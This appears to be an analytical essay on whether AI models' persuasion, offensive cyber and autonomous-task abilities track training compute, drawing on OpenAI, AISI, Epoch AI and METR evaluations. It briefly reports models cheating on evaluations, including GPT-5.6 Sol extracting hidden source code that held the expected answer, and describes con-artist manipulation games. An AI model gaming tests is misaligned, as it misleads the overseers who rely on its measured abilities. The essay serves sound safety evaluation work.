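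MakeMePay, another game, gives a less clear result, because which model looks more manipulative depends on whether testers count payments or dollars. One model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another, which has just received $100, to hand some over. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of games and deep research in 36%. But GPT-4.5 tended to ask for just two or three dollars, and deep research collected more in total, 21% of the money available.

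The target in both games was GPT-4o, the model on which OpenAI had built GPT-4.5. The scores are therefore weak evidence about persuading people, which other researchers have tested directly. In a test closer to ordinary persuasion, human judges compared model-written arguments with human replies from an online debating forum. GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and deep research all scored between the 80th and 90th percentile of human writers.

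Pre-training came out ahead more clearly on factual knowledge. On PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly known facts about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly, o1 55% and GPT-4o 28%. This matches what OpenAI expected from the two approaches. The GPT-4.5 card described larger pre-training as a way to make a model's picture of the world more accurate and reduce invented facts, and reasoning training as a way to solve complex problems in science and logic.

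These results count against even the weakest version of the one-number hypothesis, which only requires the model with the higher E to do better on every test. GPT-4.5 beat deep research by 48 percentage points at MakeMeSay and lost to it by 45 on professional CTFs, so no pair of E values can rank the two models correctly on both tests. The same is true of GPT-4.5 and o1, because GPT-4.5 answered many more factual questions about people correctly but fixed fewer software bugs. OpenAI's two ways of improving its models had produced different hazard profiles, and it would be misleading to call one simply more dangerous than the other.

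### Other explanations for the gaps

This was not a controlled experiment. The comparison with deep research is the least fair because OpenAI had trained that model specifically to use tools over many steps, so its advantage cannot all come from reasoning in the narrow sense.

Web access also distorted some of deep research's results. With browsing, it solved 70% of the professional CTFs, but OpenAI found that in many attempts it had come across published solutions to the same challenges. Removing these attempts lowered the single-attempt success rate on professional CTFs from 29.6% to 17.7%. After this correction, browsing made no clear difference to CTF scores. The 47% in the table comes from runs without web access, so finding solutions online cannot explain it.

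The scaffold can matter as much as the model. OpenAI ran GPT-4.5's agentic tasks in a scaffold it had written for o1, and METR also used one optimised for o1, so both may have underestimated GPT-4.5. Results for o3-mini show how large such effects can be. The model fixed 39% of the bugs in SWE-bench with a standard scaffold, while a slightly different version fixed 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. On a test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own engineers, o3-mini scored 0%, apparently because it kept calling a tool that did not exist.

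Training after pre-training can also change scores substantially without any change in the reasoning method. GPT-4.5 completed 25% of the agentic tasks before its safety training and 40% when released. Among the reasoning models, o1 solved 13% of the collegiate CTFs, while its predecessor, o1-preview, solved 25%. OpenAI attributes most of this difference to o1-preview being better at following instructions. A gap of about 10 points in the table therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in underlying skill.

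OpenAI also revised the CTF set between reports, changing fewer than 10% of the challenges, mainly to fix faults. It acknowledged that the older version may have underestimated o1, which makes GPT-4.5's small lead over o1 on the easier challenges doubtful.

Kahn notes that reasoning models also get much of their ability from test-time compute, whereas GPT-4.5 could not work through a problem in the same way before answering. The comparison therefore reflects differences in both training and use, and the scores cannot show how much reasoning training would achieve if all models had the same amount of compute per question. This matters less for safety than for theory, since an attacker would get the finished model, including its long chains of reasoning.

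The most serious gap in the evidence is that the amount of compute used to train the reasoning models is unpublished, so nobody outside OpenAI can plot these four models against training compute. Any claim about how much compute reasoning training saved depends on those figures, but the conclusion that the models' strengths differ does not, because it comes from comparing each model's results across tests.

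### A rough compute-equivalent gain for reasoning training

GPT-4o makes it possible to attempt an estimate anyway. Suppose that o1 started from a pre-trained model comparable to GPT-4o, that GPT-4.5 had 10 times GPT-4o's effective compute, and that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. None of these is an established fact. The compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training on a given test is then

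gain = 10^[(o1 − GPT-4o) / (GPT-4.5 − GPT-4o)]

with each model's name standing for its score. If o1 improved on GPT-4o by exactly as much as GPT-4.5 did, reasoning training was worth 10 times the compute. If it improved by twice as much, the gain is 100. OpenAI's reports give most of GPT-4o's scores as differences from other models, from which the missing values follow.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | Implied gain |
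|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | 28 | 78 | 55 | 3 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 41 | 56 | 59 | 16 |
| BioLP-Bench | about 20 | 29 | 33–34 | about 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 31–33 | 38 | 48 | 270–1,000 |
| ProtocolQA | about 16 | 18 | 24 | 10,000 |

The last figure is not credible because GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on ProtocolQA by only two questions out of 108, and chance could easily move a score by four. If GPT-4.5 had gained six points instead of two, the implied gain would have been about 20. The SWE-bench figure is also uncertain because GPT-4.5 and o1 may not have used the same scaffold.

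The contrast between PersonQA and SWE-bench is more informative than any single figure. Reasoning training improved o1's recall of facts about people (PersonQA) less than scaling pre-training up to GPT-4.5's level would have, but it improved o1's bug fixing (SWE-bench) more. This holds even if the factor of 10 is really 3 or 100, because it depends only on o1 scoring below GPT-4.5 on PersonQA and above it on SWE-bench. The gain gᵢ therefore differed between skills, contrary to the one-number hypothesis.

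### Can effective compute absorb reasoning training?

Adding the compute used for reasoning training to that used for pre-training gives a more complete count of physical compute, but it does not capture the effect of reasoning training. Suppose reinforcement learning takes a tenth as much compute as pre-training. The total rises by 10%, and an ordinary scaling law predicts almost no change in any score. If the model nevertheless improves as much as it would have with 100 times the compute, nearly all of the improvement has to be counted as an efficiency gain, which differs from test to test.

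A broad index such as the ECI averages over those differences. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. It acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field. A model with reasoning training could therefore get a reasonable overall score that understates its coding ability and overstates its factual recall.

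Epoch AI puts its single-field versions of the index on the same scale as the general one, so they show how large such deviations are. In its example, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, and less well elsewhere. When Epoch AI launched the index, a rise of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A five-point deviation in a dangerous skill could therefore matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to release a model.

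Epoch AI has also found that the best score on the ECI rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before it. The scale's units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between slopes are meaningful, and this one shows that the rate nearly doubled. In the earlier estimates, physical compute grows fivefold a year and better methods contribute a factor of 3, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, a 90% faster rise means that effective compute grows by a factor of 15^1.9, or about 170, a year. If physical compute kept growing at the same pace, the contribution of better methods would have to rise from a factor of 3 a year to about 34.

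Reasoning training is an obvious candidate for part of that increase, although OpenAI published its report on o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the estimated change. The data are noisy, so the estimated date could easily be off by a few months. Other improvements in methods or faster spending may also have contributed. The acceleration is in general capability, so it cannot show whether hacking, biology and persuasion sped up by the same amount, and the OpenAI results suggest that they would not have.

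There is still a good argument that pre-training compute matters. Interconnects cites work on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and follow-up research in which reinforcement learning worked better on larger models. If so, the two kinds of training multiply each other's effects, and a large pre-trained model has potential that its first test scores don't show. Interconnects considered GPT-4.5 a frontier model largely for this reason, and expected it to matter most once developers combined it with other lines of progress. Altman had already said that GPT-5 would combine the two approaches.

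On this view, GPT-4.5's score of 2% on professional CTFs applied to the version OpenAI released in February 2025 and was a poor guide to what the same pre-trained network might do after reasoning training. A developer could have added that training later without repeating the expensive pre-training run. A safety assessment based on the released version would then have been out of date, even though the model's pre-training compute had not changed.

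## Has offensive cyber skill moved ahead of general capability?

OpenAI's tests in early 2025 showed that hacking skill does not always rise with general ability among models released within three months of each other. The tests could not show whether hacking was improving faster than other skills over a longer period. Showing that requires repeating the same measurement on successive generations of models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of advanced models since 2023.

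### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's cyber skill by the length of the security tasks it can complete. The tasks are self-contained, such as working out what a compiled program does or breaking into a web application. A task's length is the time a security expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It runs a model on every task and calculates how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls below 80%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

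AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and T is the doubling time. A shorter doubling time means faster progress.

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and runs it in a simple scaffold. It acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do, but without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may have come from shortcuts and overstate the models' skill.

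### Hacking and software engineering up to early 2026

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. The British government publicised that figure in December in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 a year at the older rate and 5.9 at the newer one.

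Such estimates depend heavily on the starting date. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, built a separate cyber horizon from 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and 2 million tokens, so its horizons are not directly comparable with AISI's. The shorter doubling time since 2024 still supports the view that progress sped up around the time reasoning training arrived.

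For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's time horizons for software engineering, also at 80% success and starting with o1-preview. It got 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year. Software skill may therefore have grown slightly faster than hacking skill, but there may be no real difference, because leaving out a single model could move AISI's cyber estimate to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

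Up to February 2026, the horizons provide no evidence that hacking was improving faster than software engineering, the skill most closely related to it. This doesn't show that hacking improved only as fast as general capability, because software engineering may itself have been improving faster than, say, biology or persuasion, and hacking could have risen with it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, were well above both the 8-month trend and the 4.7-month trend. AISI's suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

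These results make it hard to say how far above trend the models were. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so a model that completes every task could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. AISI also has few human timings for the six longest tasks. It left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, but a single model has a limited effect on a fitted trend.

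### Whole attacks, and two versions of one model

AISI's cyber ranges are a better guide to what these models could do in a longer operation. In The Last Ones, an agent starts without login credentials and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. The network has four subnets and around 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the range. The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Neither range had anyone defending it.

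The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's first results. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower. On separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Many readers concluded that the two models were equally good at hacking.

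But AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved before training was complete. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, up from 0. With so few attempts, two equally able checkpoints would produce a lead of at least 6 to 3 by chance nearly one time in five, and a lead of at least 3 to 0 about one time in ten. The results on these two ranges alone therefore make a real improvement likely but don't prove it. Other benchmarks also show a large gap between the checkpoints.

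AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model. This is a problem for anyone who schedules tests by effective compute. Two checkpoints of one model usually differ far less in training than two generations do, so a rule that requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute would very probably have treated the two checkpoints as the same system.

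### How far ahead of the cyber trend?

Epoch AI combined the public evidence in its Cyber-ECI, the cybersecurity version of its capabilities index. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a Cyber-ECI based on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

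The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains much of the public disagreement about Mythos. Some of the rest arose because scores on several of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were nearly at their maximum, so a better model could not score much higher. The difference became clear on newer tests such as ExploitGym, which has 898 real flaws in browser, operating-system and other software. A model passes each task only if it uses the flaw to run code of its choosing.

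Combining these tests required some judgement. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws in the benchmark can lead to that result, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. It found that its conclusions held for any ceiling of 50% or more. Both estimates of the lead also depend on the assumption that progress before April 2026 followed a straight line.

### Why the Cyber-ECI cannot compare speeds

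Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against plotting the Cyber-ECI next to the general index to see which rises faster, because its method forces every domain to rise at the general pace.

The reason lies in the formula behind the index. Turned around, it gives the capability C that a score s implies on a benchmark with difficulty D_b and slope α_b:

C = D_b + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α_b

Suppose general capability rises by 1 unit a year, while ln(s / (1 − s)) on hacking benchmarks rises by 3 units a year. Epoch AI first fits the general and cyber benchmarks together, which gives the hacking benchmarks a slope of 3. It then keeps the slopes fixed and calculates each model's Cyber-ECI from its hacking scores. This step divides the rise of 3 by the slope of 3, so the Cyber-ECI rises by 1 unit a year. If ln(s / (1 − s)) had risen by only 0.5 units a year, the slope would have been 0.5 and the Cyber-ECI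 would still have risen by 1.

The index still shows a sudden jump. If a model's hacking result is 3 units higher than expected from its general capability, its Cyber-ECI is 1 unit higher than its general score. The index can therefore show that Mythos Preview departed from the usual relationship between hacking and general capability. But if hacking had been improving three times as fast as general capability for years, the index would show both rising at the same rate.

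Time horizons do not have this problem, since an hour of expert work is the same unit in every field. Although AISI and METR use different tasks and somewhat different sets of models, the similar doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months are better evidence about long-run speed than the Cyber-ECI.

### Was Mythos ahead in everything?

A model can be 7 months ahead of the cyber trend without its hacking being ahead of its general capability. Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's previous models, and the one-number hypothesis predicts that extra effective compute will raise every skill. If effective compute grows 15 to 30 times a year, a 7-month lead corresponds to about 5 to 7 times as much of it. The ends of Epoch AI's interval for the lead correspond to factors of roughly 2 and 40. If Mythos Preview had 5 to 7 times the effective compute that was usual for its date, its hacking ability matched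 the hypothesis, and its general capability should also have been about 7 months ahead.

Whether Mythos marks an acceleration in general capability is disputed. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes non-public benchmarks. *Claude Mythos #3*, from the newsletter thezvi, describes Anthropic's scores as following a remarkably clear trend line until Mythos breaks above it. It also reports a counterargument from the technology writer Ramez Naam, who converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's public scale. Naam argued that Claude models had consistently been well below OpenAI's on that scale, and that Mythos moved them narrowly ahead. That would be a break in Anthropic's own trend but not an acceleration for the industry.

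Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. The newsletter's author thinks it is, but would compare Mythos with earlier Claude models. He reasons that something about the index's tests held those models back and that Mythos presumably has the same weaknesses, so catching up with OpenAI is itself a break from Claude's previous trend.

The industry-wide comparison seems better for judging whether hacking moved ahead, because Epoch AI's cyber trend also covers all developers. If Naam is right, Mythos Preview was roughly on trend in general capability and several months ahead in hacking. That casts doubt on a general acceleration, but it also makes the jump in hacking harder to explain by general progress. If the model was instead far above the industry's general trend, that lead could account for most of its lead in hacking. The early checkpoint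 cannot help settle this, because Epoch AI has enough results to give it a Cyber-ECI but no general score.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about language models, went further, writing that Mythos was not even better at biology than its predecessor and was "tuned to particular things". Some of Anthropic's results count against this. Mythos scored 89% on a test about figures in biology papers, up from its predecessor's 75.1% and above the 77% scored by human experts. On ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find items on a computer screen, the score rose from 83% to 93%. Reading figures is only a small part of biology, so Marcus could be right about other parts, but the model did improve at more than hacking.

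### Building exploits and finding flaws

The evidence for a jump is much better for exploit development than for vulnerability discovery. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in a program, and exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. For example, if a program can be made to write past the end of a block of memory, the attacker has to find the exact input that makes the program run the attacker's code.

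In exploit development, benchmark results match Anthropic's own tests. Earlier models could rarely build an exploit that runs arbitrary code, but Mythos Preview often did. It also exploited every flaw in a set of 405 Ethereum smart contracts that attackers had already stolen from. On CyScenarioBench, which requires carrying out an entire attack, it succeeded in 29.2% of runs, compared with 16.6% for Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.8 and 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

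Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding software flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it used public records of flaws instead. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software.

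Spending may account for much of that rise. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and companies that search their code much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. Separating the effect of spending from the effect of a better model would require running an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget.

AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do. This suggests that the necessary knowledge was already widespread. But AISLE's claim is only about recognition, and recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program, where most of the code is harmless.

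The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, also had Mythos Preview search their code. It reported one minor flaw and four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, since other AI scanners had checked the code before. The result fits that reading, but curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world and may have had very little left to find, which makes it a poor test for differences between two strong models.

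Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview probably improved discovery mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A model that can build an exploit can also use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Curl's maintainers and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, both remarked on how few false alarms there were, though in curl's case there were four for every real flaw. If false alarms do fall, reviewers can deal with more reports in the same time, which could matter in practice even if the model finds no flaws that its predecessors would have missed.

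### A by-product of general progress, or a target?

The Decoder reports that AISI sees offensive cyber skill as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, and Anthropic has explained Mythos similarly. AISI was more cautious than the headlines. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI as saying that *if* hacking skill is emerging this way, further increases could follow quickly.

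The similar doubling times for hacking and software engineering support the by-product account. So do the large gains that models from two companies made within weeks of each other, although outsiders cannot rule out that both companies were training for security work at the same time. Developers have good commercial reasons to include security exercises in training, since defenders pay for the same skills. Exploits also suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check whether they work.

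The two accounts could also both be partly right. If a developer trains a model intensively on coding and long computer tasks, its hacking may improve without any security exercises. Hacking ability would then be a by-product of progress in those areas, and a model of equal general capability that was stronger in mathematics or factual recall would not have the same ability. Marcus could be right that Anthropic tuned Mythos to particular things even if hacking was not one of them.

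If the by-product account is right, a model's Cyber-ECI should be close to what its software-engineering score predicts, even where both differ from its general score. If targeted training is the cause, Cyber-ECI should be higher than either score predicts. A developer could test this by leaving the security exercises out of one of two otherwise identical training runs. The comparison would also show whether removing the exercises makes a model safer. The by-product account suggests it might make little difference.

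### Results since September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI describes it as a significant increase in cybersecurity capability over GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare the two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved (of 226) | 34 | 86 |
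| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber provides some of the missing evidence on discovery. It uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a model often has to find an unknown vulnerability before it can exploit one. Astra found several that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on the same challenges, including one in a widely used database and another in a browser. Higher spending is an unlikely explanation, since Irregular found that Astra's successful runs would have cost substantially less if both models had the same price per token.

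Irregular's difficulty ratings are less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges rated easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so the ratings did not predict its success rate within these three levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category.

The evasion scores hardly moved, while the other scores in the table rose and two of them more than doubled, so "offensive cyber skill" is a mixture of skills that did not all improve together. Either hiding from defenders draws on different abilities from breaking in, or Astra's training did little to improve the abilities that hiding requires.

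The contrast was even sharper on AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has automated protection on its machines and three separate systems for managing accounts. The goal was to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse, and AISI deliberately planted no route to it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, in all 12.

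AISI had spent five months building the range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber progress in 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them.

Although a test that only counted successes would have rated the two models as equal, the newer one was faster and much cheaper to run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

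Several features of the test made the attack easier. No human team was watching the network, the developers' safeguards were off, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although AISI had meant them to break in from outside. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum because the models showed new kinds of behaviour, forming hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, running experiments and building their own tools.

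On a pass-or-fail test, gradual progress can produce a change from no successes to nothing but successes, which looks like a break in the trend. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument about Mythos, as thezvi reports. If an ability rises by one point a year and a test counts only tasks that need 120 points, the score will jump from 0% to 100% in one year. Alexander noted that scores on an older hacking benchmark had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. FrontierCyber, where Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as its predecessor, is therefore a better measure of the improvement than Zero Energy, although the jump is what matters to a company with a network like the simulated one.

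These tests don't show that Astra's hacking moved ahead of its general capability, because they compare its hacking only with earlier hacking. Its general results are mixed. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it came last in OpenAI's tables among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploits for browser flaws, but scored 39% on a version without historical vulnerabilities. Part of the perfect score may therefore have come from what the model had read about old flaws, and an index that relied on such tests would then exaggerate its lead in hacking.

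### How far behind are open models?

Another way to compare hacking skill with general capability is to measure how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in each. If a single number determined both, an open model should be equally far behind in each.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Their lag in general capability is estimated at about 4 months. The 4-month figure for hacking comes from AISI's short tasks, where GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The 7-month figure comes from the cyber ranges. On one of these, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November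 2025.

Open models seem about as far behind on isolated security tasks as they are in general, and up to three months further behind on whole attacks. Three months corresponds to roughly a factor of 2 in effective compute. AISI treats the evidence from the ranges as weaker because it has few of them. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going, which would be a shortfall in general autonomy.

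The comparison so far covers only the period before the jump of April 2026. AISI says its result cannot be used to predict whether open models will reproduce what Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did. Its joint test with the US government's AI testing centre found that Kimi K3, a later open model, trailed the leading American closed models in hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless expects open models with skills like Astra's during 2027, Help Net Security reports. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, such models would arrive between January and April.

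## Does the length of task a model can finish alone follow training compute?

The ability to keep a long plan going, which GLM-5.2 may have lacked, matters beyond hacking. A model that can work for many hours without help could run an attack, a fraud or a research project with nobody checking its steps. The usual measure of this ability is METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially since 2019. Training compute has also grown exponentially, but that alone doesn't show that one drives the other.

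### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

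P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 0.86, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes should succeed on 80% of 20-minute tasks and 20% of 500-minute tasks. Because h and k fix the whole curve, the 80% horizon is calculated from them, not measured separately.

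The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Task length is also only a rough guide to difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to the end of the task set

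METR's 50% horizons for some of the leading models are:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

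That is at least eight doublings in just over three years. The first four figures come from January 2026, when METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of its task suite. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task models can finish alone, called their time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but part of that acceleration came from using a new set of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 109 days. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper.

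The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length could still distort the doubling time, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

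METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, it needs tasks that the model often fails, and version 1.1 has too few of these for the newest models.

Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. METR's (2026) September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 used just five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

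METR updated its measurements in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results on tasks relevant to AI research. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models were therefore still improving beyond what the old task set could measure.

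### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A longer horizon does not always seem to require more training compute. GPT-4.5 had a horizon of about 30 minutes in February 2025, and GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up the training that comes after pre-training.

The two horizons come from different versions of METR's suite, so their ratio of 7 is misleading. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the older version, which is closer to the test GPT-4.5 took. That is still 4.6 times GPT-4.5's horizon. The estimate for GPT-4.5 was rough, but it would have to be too low by more than a factor of 4 to reverse the order.

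The compute comparison is less certain because OpenAI has published neither figure. It also covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A company or regulator that looked only at the final run would still have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

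The pair is evidence against using *training* compute as a guide to autonomy. It is still consistent with autonomy rising with effective compute, because better methods could have given GPT-5 more effective compute from less training compute. How much more GPT-5 would have needed depends on how quickly the horizon rises with effective compute.

### A model of the horizon as a function of compute

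Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the assumption that the horizon h depends only on effective compute. With C for training compute and A for the efficiency gain, they conclude that the relationship is a power law:

h = constant × (A × C)^γ

The exponent γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. They also assume that A improves through experiments, which need compute of their own. If X is the compute spent on experiments, then

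dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as methods improve, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. When X grows exponentially, A soon settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of X. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, it follows that

growth rate of h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute

If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would therefore grow half as fast too. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, to forecast that models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033. Extending the existing trend gives 2029.

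The paper's figures also imply that γ is about 0.5 if the horizon doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate as its models' horizons, and the paper estimates that methods improved 3.5-fold a year, so γ is ln 3.3 / (ln 3.3 + ln 3.5). Doubling the horizon then takes about four times as much effective compute.

On that basis, GPT-5 needed about 20 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5 to reach a horizon 4.6 times as long. If its training compute was no larger, all of that increase must have come from better methods in less than six months. At the average rate of progress in methods, 3.5-fold a year, they would have supplied less than a factor of 2. An analyst who relied on that rate would have badly underestimated GPT-5's autonomy.

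### Why two exponential trends always match

Whitfill and colleagues present compute and horizon as two nearly parallel straight lines on a logarithmic chart. This looks like good evidence that one drives the other, but any two exponential trends would look much the same. Suppose the horizon grows as e^(at) and compute as e^(bt), where t is now calendar time. Eliminating t gives

log h = constant + (a/b) × log C

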